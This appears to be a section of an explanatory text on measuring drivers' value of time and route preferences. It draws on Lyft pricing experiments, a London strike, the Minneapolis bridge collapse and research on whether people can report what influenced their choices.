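### Random prices and waits at Lyft

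The ride-hailing company Lyft also raises its prices when demand is high, which is often when waits are long. *The Value of Time in the United States* (Goldszmidt, List and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that removed this correlation, covering 3.7 million customers in 13 cities. The first began in December 2015 and lasted eight weeks. Lyft randomly assigned customers to normal or longer waits, and to low, normal or high prices. To lengthen a wait, it skipped the nearest drivers, which added about 1.6 minutes on average. Completed rides cost about 2.5% more at the high-price setting and 2% less at the low-price setting.

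Across both experiments, a 1% longer wait reduced ride requests by about 0.043%, and a 1% higher price reduced them by about 0.59%, so a 1% longer wait had the same effect as a 0.073% higher price. For a $14 ride with a 3-minute wait, 1.8 seconds of waiting were worth about 1 cent, or roughly $20 an hour. Using the actual average price and wait, the researchers estimate $19.38 an hour.

The $19.38 estimate is the value of time passengers spend waiting for a car, and the experiments don't show which roads people prefer. Passengers can answer emails indoors while they wait, which drivers can't do in traffic. The researchers assume that people value a minute of waiting the same as a minute in the car, and say that no experiment has tested this. An analyst who used $19.38 as the value of driving time would have to make the same assumption, and also assume that drivers are similar to Lyft customers.

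Lyft customers saw the estimated wait before they decided, so they had less need to guess than drivers beside an express lane. But they often had to guess the price. In the first experiment, only about a third of sessions showed an estimated fare in dollars. In the other sessions, customers saw at most a surcharge, such as 25%, and had to work out the fare themselves.

The value of time was also 50% higher in the rush hours than at other times. In the second experiment, which lengthened waits by at least 60, 150 or 240 seconds at randomly chosen places and times, each minute was worth more when the wait was longer. In Los Angeles, by contrast, drivers paid less per minute when they saved more time. Both patterns could come from deadlines. A short wait does no harm until it makes a passenger late, and a driver who is already running late may need to save only two minutes. Bento and colleagues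 think urgency may help explain the high value of time at Lyft, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure urgency separately.

### When the usual route closes

A closure can show whether people knew about their alternatives. A strike on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the London Underground's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. The cards record where a passenger enters and leaves the network but not the route in between, so the researchers could see a change of route only if the commuter entered or left at a different station.

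They compared commuters whom the strike disrupted with those it did not, using three definitions of disruption. They also looked separately at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same journey on all ten working days before the strike.

| Who counts as disrupted | Fall in use of the old journey, relative to other commuters | Extra share of the most regular commuters who had switched a week later |
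|---|---|---|
| People who made a different journey during the strike | 5.7 points | 5.4 points |
| People whose usual entry or exit station closed | 0.9 points | 2.6 points |
| People whose journeys during the strike took at least 20% more or less time than usual | 2.1 points | 1.2 points |

Larcom and colleagues prefer the estimates in the first row, because the other definitions miss some people who had to change their route, for instance when a connecting station closed. But some people who made a different journey during the strike had their own reasons, such as a temporary job at another office, and might have kept travelling differently anyway. Station closures had less to do with commuters' plans. The true effect probably lies between the estimates in the first two rows.

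Commuters who kept their new journey after the strike could have gone back to the old one, so they apparently preferred the new one. A model trained on their January trips would have wrongly inferred that they preferred the old journey. Most commuters did go back, which is some evidence that their usual journey suited them, although the alternatives would have seemed worse than usual on a network crowded by the strike. The strike also provides no evidence about better routes that nobody had to try.

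Lack of information seems to be part of the explanation. The Underground map shows how lines connect but distorts distances. Covent Garden and Leicester Square are only 260 metres apart, yet many people pay to take the train between them. In most of the researchers' comparisons, the strike had a larger effect on commuters who started or ended their journeys where the map was more distorted. Drivers with an accurate digital map might learn less from a closure.

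Commuters might also have known that better routes could exist but found looking for them too much trouble. People who travelled differently during the strike later spent about 1% less time on their journeys than the others, saving about 20 seconds each way. The researchers calculate that 40 seconds a day over four years is worth about £380, far more than the trouble of trying another route once. Their figure relies on a life-satisfaction study that puts a very high price on commuting. At £10 an hour, the saving would be worth about £100, which still seems large compared with the trouble of one trial. With the closed-station definition, the saving is less than half as large. In the 2017 published version, Larcom and colleagues say only that search costs "alone" are an unlikely explanation.

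Some commuters may have stayed on the new route out of habit. The researchers think two days is too short to form a habit, and they describe a commuter who alternated between the old and new journeys before settling on the new one. Habit is much harder to rule out after a longer closure.

### The bridge in Minneapolis

The I-35W bridge over the Mississippi in Minneapolis, which carried about 140,000 vehicles a day, collapsed on 1 August 2007. Its replacement opened on 18 September 2008. Zhu, Levinson and colleagues report in *The traffic and behavioral effects of the I-35W Mississippi River bridge collapse* that traffic took several weeks to settle into a new pattern as travellers learned and adjusted.

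The collapse was unrelated to drivers' preferences, but it is harder to interpret than the strike. Diverted traffic changed conditions on other roads, so there was no obvious group of unaffected drivers to compare with.

The University of Minnesota's *Of road networks and travel patterns* reports that researchers could account for only 90,000 of the 140,000 daily crossings afterwards. The transport researcher David Levinson concluded that the other 50,000 trips no longer crossed the river. A route choice model takes each trip's origin and destination as given, so it would have assigned all 140,000 crossings to other bridges and predicted far too much traffic there.

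When the new bridge opened, many drivers did not return. In The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Detour*, Levinson suggests that the route they had switched to was perhaps as good, or that they had developed a new habit. In *A Model of Bridge Choice Across the Mississippi River in Minneapolis*, Carrion and Levinson (2011) combined GPS records with a survey and found that drivers who used the new bridge chose it mainly because it saved time and was more reliable.

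Carrion and Levinson (2012), in *Route choice dynamics after a link restoration*, later studied how drivers decide to give up a route. They followed the morning commutes of 65 drivers after the new bridge opened, and measured how long each driver kept using the same bridge before switching to another for at least two commutes in a row. Drivers seemed to judge each travel time as acceptable or not. Their decision to leave depended on how often their trips were acceptable, their earlier experience and their opinion of the alternatives.

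In the models described so far, each extra minute makes drivers a little less likely to choose a route. A driver with a threshold may instead ignore one extra minute, then switch routes after a week of slow mornings. If many drivers behave this way, an experiment that adds one minute to a route could suggest that they hardly care about time, while one that adds ten could suggest that they care a lot. The 65 drivers were volunteers with an average age of 51, so their thresholds may not be typical of the city's drivers.

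### Randomising what the app recommends

An experiment can correct only the weights of the things it varies. A random toll would not show whether drivers who avoid left turns dislike the turns themselves or the queues. To find out, a city could add turning lanes at randomly chosen junctions and see whether drivers still avoided turning left there.

A navigation company could use the same approach to separate its own influence from drivers' preferences. In the earlier example, drivers didn't mind left turns, but half of them followed an app that avoided them, which made each turn look as bad as a minute and a half of driving. Suppose the app now picks its suggestion at random:

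| Suggested route | Share who take the 12-minute route without left turns |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes, no left turns | 63% |
| 10 minutes, two left turns | 13% |

The app's suggestion changes the share by 50 percentage points, so half of the drivers follow it. When the app suggests the 10-minute route, the 13% of drivers who take the other route must all come from the half who choose for themselves, and they make up 27% of that half. If a minute has a weight of 0.5, the two extra minutes explain this share completely, so left turns get a weight of zero.

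The calculation assumes that every driver either follows the app or ignores it. But drivers may treat a suggestion as information about traffic, follow it when they have no strong view, and stop trusting the app after it has sent them on slow routes a few times. Their response would depend on what they believe about the app as well as on what they value. To avoid annoying users, a company might also randomise only between routes that take almost the same time. The results would then show how drivers choose when the difference in time is small, but would be weak evidence of whether they would accept a ten-minute detour.

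## Can drivers say what influenced their routes?

Asking drivers what influenced their routes is cheaper than running an experiment with tolls, and it can reveal things that GPS traces don't record, such as a passenger's request or the fact that a driver had never heard of a road. But people often give reasons for a choice without knowing whether those reasons influenced it.

### Two surveys in Pittsburgh

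Besides logging the taxis, Ziebart and colleagues asked the drivers how strongly various circumstances influenced their routes, on a scale from 1 (no influence) to 5 (strong influence). The researchers used the answers to help decide what to add to their model.

| Circumstance | Average rating | What the model included |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 4.50 | Accident reports |
| Construction | 4.42 | Reports of closed roads and lanes |
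| Time of day | 4.31 | Separate weights for five parts of the day |
| Sporting events | 4.27 | Nothing specific |
| Weather | 3.62 | Nothing specific |

The ratings don't show whether a factor draws a driver to a road or keeps her off it. A driver who rates time of day a 5 may avoid the interstate at rush hour because it is jammed, or take it because the side streets are worse. The ratings also don't measure how large a factor's effect is, so she may be willing to drive two minutes farther to avoid roadworks, or fifteen.

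It is also unclear whether a rating describes a typical trip or only the trips on which the circumstance comes up. Suppose accidents send a driver on a 10-minute detour once in 50 trips, while the time of day adds a minute to every trip. Accidents add an average of 12 seconds per trip and the time of day adds 60, yet she could reasonably rate accidents higher. Small differences between average ratings also mean little. Accidents would have had the same average rating as sporting events if about six of the 25 drivers had rated accidents one point lower.

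The researchers added the time features and the traffic reports to the model together, so its slightly better predictions can't show whether accidents matter more to drivers than the time of day does.

A proper test would compare each driver's ratings with her own routes. Suppose a driver crosses the river by the stadium bridge on 73% of ordinary evenings but only 27% of game nights. The game has made the bridge 2 units less attractive, which is equivalent to four minutes if a minute has a weight of 0.5. If drivers who rated sporting events 5 changed their routes more than those who rated them 2, the analyst could learn something about individual drivers from their ratings. The analyst could also remove one circumstance at a time from the model and see how much worse the model predicts the trips where that circumstance applied.

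The Pittsburgh data might have included too few useful trips for this. If one in 20 trips fell on a game night and one in ten of those crossed the river near the stadium, each driver's roughly 360 trips would have included about two useful ones.

The 21 students who chose routes on maps gave more informative answers, because an analyst can measure the features of a chosen route. For the endpoints they knew best, 11 of them used two routes, depending on the situation, and four used three. An analyst who saw only the vote totals would miss most of this variation and conclude that rush hours and snow hardly mattered, because the most popular route received six to eight votes in each of the six situations. Google and Microsoft both recommended a route that received seven of the 126 votes.

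The students also rated driving situations, from "avoid at all costs" to "always prefer". Fourteen liked longer routes without stops, but the question didn't specify how much longer. Eight said they would avoid getting stuck behind a slow driver at all costs. Taken literally, this means they would accept a detour of any length, which is implausible. An analyst can use such a scale to separate people who like a situation from those who dislike it, but can't convert its points into minutes of extra driving.

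### Do people know what sways their choices?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) makes the best-known case against believing people's answers about what influenced their choices. In one study it describes, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them.

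Nisbett and Wilson argue that people answer questions about what influenced them by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs. They support this with an experiment in which women read a job applicant's file and judged her. The researchers varied five things, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women then said how much each had influenced them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how much influence such facts would have.

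| Judgment of the applicant | Correlation of readers' reports with the real effects | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, as common sense was, but mostly wrong about the other judgments. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the exact values mean little, but the outsiders did about as well as the readers on every judgment. A driver who prefers routes with a straight first stretch may make the same kind of error. She will probably say she took the fastest road, because people expect drivers to choose routes for speed.

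Nisbett and Wilson concede that they looked for situations in which people would be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reply, argues that sceptics of introspection have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. On this view, a shopper might correctly describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair appealed to her. People may therefore be able to report how they decide, but that is little help to an analyst who wants to know how much each feature of a road contributes to a choice.

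More encouraging evidence comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes, using a table that listed nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much they had cared about each attribute. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight participants had given each attribute, and compared these estimates with the reports.

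The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 in a third study in which people chose films. About half of the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without those participants. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average prediction was 0.44, and nobody guessed higher than 0.80.

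Morris and colleagues made the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Observers saw all of one participant's choices and earned more money for describing that person's weights accurately. Their descriptions were still less accurate than the participants' own, with correlations that were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The participants therefore seem to have known something about themselves that observers couldn't infer from their choices and common sense.

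A similar comparison would have been possible in Pittsburgh, where each taxi driver could have rated what influenced her own routes and guessed a colleague's ratings. If the guesses fitted the colleague's routes as well as the colleague's own ratings did, the drivers' own ratings would reflect only what taxi drivers generally know. That knowledge would still be enough to choose a model's features, but not to tell drivers apart.

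The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look. The shoppers had no reason to think of position as a property of stockings, while participants in the later studies saw nine labelled attributes, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. A driver who picks one of three routes on her phone, each labelled with a time, a distance and a toll, is in much the same situation as the later participants, but one who turns off a street at dusk because something about it looks unpleasant has no such labels.

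Even accurate reports may be too rough for measuring a trade-off. On a scale from −1 to 1, the participants' reports about homes were off by about 0.13 on average. Suppose a driver's true weights on that scale are 0.5 for time and 0.3 for tolls, but she reports 0.63 and 0.17. Her value of time depends on the ratio of the two weights, which is 1.7 for the true weights and 3.7 for the reported ones. An analyst who relied on her report would overestimate her value of time by a factor of more than two.

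Participants were also less accurate at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Only 40% had added up graded weights, as route choice models assume every driver does. The rest took shortcuts, such as counting the attributes on which one home was better. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the shortcuts they had or hadn't used, compared with about 17% by chance. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, and those who described themselves as insightful did no better than the others. An analyst therefore can't identify the reliable drivers by asking how well they know themselves.

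### Drivers who say they ignore tolls

In *Using conditioning on observed choices to retrieve individual-specific attribute processing strategies*, Hess and Hensher (2010) analysed 16 choices that each of 205 Sydney drivers made between a current route and two hypothetical ones. The routes differed in their tolls, running costs, time in free-flowing traffic, time in slow traffic and how much the travel time varied. Afterwards, the drivers said which of these they had ignored.

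If drivers really ignored an attribute, its weight in their choices should be zero. Hess and Hensher tested this by estimating one weight for the drivers who said they had ignored the attribute and another for everyone else.

| Attribute | Share who said they ignored it | Weight among the other drivers | Weight among those who said they ignored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in free-flowing traffic | 13% | 0.081 | 0.093 |
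| Time in slow traffic | 16% | 0.100 | 0.058 |
| Running cost | 29% | 0.432 | 0.192 |
| Toll | 9% | 0.473 | 0.184 |
| Variation in travel time | 30% | 0.007 | 0.015 |

Every weight in the last column is significantly different from zero. For free-flowing traffic and variation in travel time, the weights of the two groups are not statistically distinguishable. The reports about tolls, running costs and slow traffic were informative, since drivers who said they ignored these factors gave them roughly half the usual weight.

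An analyst who believed the drivers' answers would set the toll weight to zero for 18 of them and conclude that those 18 would pay any price to save a minute. Their estimated toll weight instead implies that they would pay about 2.6 times as much as the others, assuming they care as much about time as the others do.

Hess and Hensher suggest that these drivers may have ignored tolls in some of the 16 choices, or cared less about them. The average weight would also be roughly the same if about seven of the 18 responded to tolls as strongly as everyone else and the other 11 really ignored them. When the researchers inferred from the choices who had ignored what, they found signs that some people ignored some attributes, though these were not always the people who had said so.

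All of this took place within one interview, with the attributes written out in front of the drivers. A driver explaining last month's commute has had much longer to forget what she saw. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people replace what they have forgotten with the reasons that usually explain such a choice.

### Why drivers leave the recommended route

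Researchers can help drivers remember their choices by showing them recordings of their trips. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan. They filmed the road and the inside of the car, and also recorded the navigation app. The drivers left the recommended route 153 times. In later interviews, they watched clips that began 10 seconds before each deviation and explained what had happened.

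For 94% of the deviations, drivers gave reasons that the researchers classed as practicality, such as the recommended route being longer, roundabout or counterintuitive. This category is too broad to show much more than that the driver didn't like the recommendation. "Counterintuitive" would fit almost any route a driver rejected, and watching the clips may have prompted drivers to find reasons for things they did without thinking.

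The specific answers are more useful. Some drivers left the suggested route because they missed a turn. One had to turn right in 100 meters, but there were four corners close together and he picked the wrong one. A model would infer that he preferred the road he ended up on. Other drivers found a road blocked, or avoided a narrow street because they were in a rental car. One said she sometimes ignored the app on purpose because she felt helpless whenever she had to manage without it. Road features could not capture her reason, since it could apply to any road the app suggests.

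Another driver said he would take an unfamiliar route if it saved at least 10 minutes, but not if it saved two to five. If we take him at his word, the familiar route is worth between five and ten minutes to him. To infer this range from his GPS trace, an analyst would have to wait until the app had offered him many different time savings, and know about each offer. His answer is also easy to check against his later trips.

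The recordings sometimes showed that the driver was right. One man rejected a route of about 19 minutes that was almost twice as long as his usual one, although the app marked part of his usual road as congested. He found that stretch clear and arrived in about 15 minutes. Samson and Sumi suspect that cars waiting at a traffic light had made the road look congested. An analyst who relied on the app's traffic data could have wrongly inferred that he liked congested roads.

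### When the driver has the minutes wrong

Drivers may explain their reasons honestly but have the facts wrong. In Samson and Sumi's study, trips with at least one deviation took an average of 3.1 minutes longer than the app had estimated for the recommended route, yet none of the drivers thought deviating had lengthened the trip.

This is weaker evidence of misjudgment than it seems. Eight trips with many deviations took almost 15 minutes longer and account for about 70% of the total extra time. The other 45 trips took only about one minute longer, which few people would notice. The app's estimates may also have been too low, and bad traffic can both delay drivers and lead them to deviate. To show that the drivers were wrong, the researchers would have needed to measure how long the recommended routes actually took at the time.

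Misjudged times matter most when researchers compare revealed with stated preferences. Suppose a driver values her time at $24 an hour, or 40 cents a minute. An express lane costs $4 and saves 5 minutes, but she believes it saves 10, so she is just willing to pay the toll. An analyst who measures the real saving by GPS concludes that she values her time at $48 an hour or more. On a questionnaire, she says she would pay $4 to save 10 minutes, which is $24 an hour.

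Her preferences are the same in both calculations. A city that wants to forecast how many drivers would use a similar lane should use the $48 figure as long as drivers keep overestimating the time saved. If it wants to know how much drivers value five minutes, it should use $2 rather than $4.

The gap between the two figures can arise even when people answer hypothetical questions carefully, though they may also answer carelessly. If the driver is more generous with imaginary money and offers $6 for the 10 minutes, the questionnaire yields $36 an hour. This brings the two results closer together, but only because a second error partly offsets the first.

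Researchers can separate these errors by asking drivers how much time they expect to save and comparing the answers with measured times. They should ideally ask before the driver reaches the lane, because someone who has just paid $4 has a motive to believe the lane was worth it. They also need to ask drivers who stay in the free lanes, who may care less about time or may just have a lower and more accurate estimate of how much time the lane would save.

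How researchers ask about a preference can also change the answer. Samson and Sumi describe a web survey in which drivers named the fastest route as their top consideration. But when the same drivers chose a route home on a mock navigation screen, 49% picked the most fuel-efficient route and only 18% the fastest. The drivers in Samson and Sumi's own study never gave fuel as a reason on real trips. This may be because Waze and Google Maps didn't offer a fuel-saving route at the time, or because saving fuel seems sensible to people when they see it on a screen but they forget about it when driving home.

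### What is worth asking

Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know many private facts, including what happened to them, what they were paying attention to and what they intended to do. A driver can usually say where she was going, whether she dropped off a child on the way, whether she or her passenger picked the route, and whether she saw a closed road. These answers fill some of the largest gaps in a GPS trace, and she can give them without knowing how her mind works.

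A driver can also say which routes she knows. In an earlier example, half of all drivers took a slow route by the river. Their traces couldn't show whether they all knew the faster route but liked the view, or whether 64% of them (32% of all drivers) had never heard of the faster route. A few dozen short interviews would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

If an interviewer points to a faster route on a map and asks whether the driver knew about it, some drivers will say yes to avoid looking ignorant. It is safer to ask them first to name every route they could have taken. A driver may still leave out a road she knows because it didn't come to mind, but then she probably didn't consider it when she made the trip either.

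Drivers are less able to say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a left turn, or how long a trip would take on a road they never use. They also tend to overlook influences that seem trivial, such as the order in which an app lists routes. An analyst can learn more about that order's effect by changing it and watching which routes drivers choose than by asking them.

Some drivers know what influenced their route but won't say. A taxi driver who takes a longer route to raise the fare is unlikely to admit it to an interviewer, and will probably cite traffic instead. Comparing metered trips with flat-fare trips is a more reliable way to detect this motive than asking.

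### Putting answers and traces into one model

The simplest way to use an answer is to add it to the model as another feature, but this can introduce a new error. In the example with the unrecorded queue, drivers didn't mind left turns, but on half the trips a queue delayed the 10-minute route with two of them, and the alternative took 12 minutes. Suppose the analyst now asks every driver whether there was a queue. Out of 200 trips, the truth is:

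| | Took the left-turn route | Took the other route |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 27 | 73 |
| No queue | 73 | 27 |

If every driver answers correctly, the 100 trips without a queue are enough to estimate the weight of left turns. On those trips, 27% of drivers took the slower route, exactly the share expected from its two extra minutes alone, so left turns have a weight of zero. But suppose a third of those 27 drivers say there was a queue because it sounds like a good reason. The analyst now finds 91 trips with no reported queue, and only 18 of those drivers, or 20%, took the slower route. Drivers seem to like left turns, as if each one saved them 24 seconds.

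The answers caused this error because they depended partly on the choice they were supposed to explain. A better model treats the queue as something hidden that affects both the route and the answer:

*P*(route, answer) = Σ *P*(*q*) × *P*(route | *q*) × *P*(answer | *q*, route)

where the sum runs over the two possibilities for *q*, a queue or no queue. The last term allows for drivers who invent a queue. The analyst can estimate how often they do so by placing cameras at a few junctions. If a third of the drivers who detoured without a queue claim to have seen one, the 18 who admit that there was none stand for 27, and the weight of a left turn returns to zero.

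Hess and Hensher (2013), in *Making use of respondent reported processing information to understand attribute importance*, apply the same idea to attributes that people say they ignored. They treat the reports as evidence of each attribute's underlying importance, which can't be observed directly, without assuming that every report is true. In their model, a driver who says she ignored the toll probably gives it less weight, but her choices can still show that she responds to it.

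Hypothetical questions can also present choices that drivers don't face on real roads. In the city where every minute saved comes with another kilometre of wide road, GPS traces show only that the weight of a minute and the value of a kilometre of wide road add up to 0.5. A questionnaire can separate the two by first describing two roads of the same width, one of them two minutes faster. Suppose 73% of drivers choose the faster road, which gives it an advantage of 1 unit. The next question offers a narrow road that saves two minutes or a slower route with two more kilometres of wide road, and 62% choose the narrow road. The faster road's advantage is now 0.5 units, so a kilometre of wide road is worth half a minute.

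Combining the questionnaire with the traces gives a weight of about 0.33 for a minute and 0.17 for a kilometre of wide road. The questionnaire alone would have given 0.5 and 0.25, and an analyst using those weights would predict that 82% of drivers take the fast, wide road on real trips, when only 73% do. Drivers choose more consistently on paper because queues and passengers don't influence them there. The analyst should therefore take the ratio of the weights from the questionnaire and their overall size from the traces.

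Questionnaire answers are a reliable guide to drivers' preferences only if drivers make the same trade-offs in the questionnaire as on real trips. The analyst can check this with a factor that varies in both, such as tolls. If drivers give up two minutes to save a dollar on real trips but only one minute in the questionnaire, the analyst has less reason to trust their answers about wide roads.
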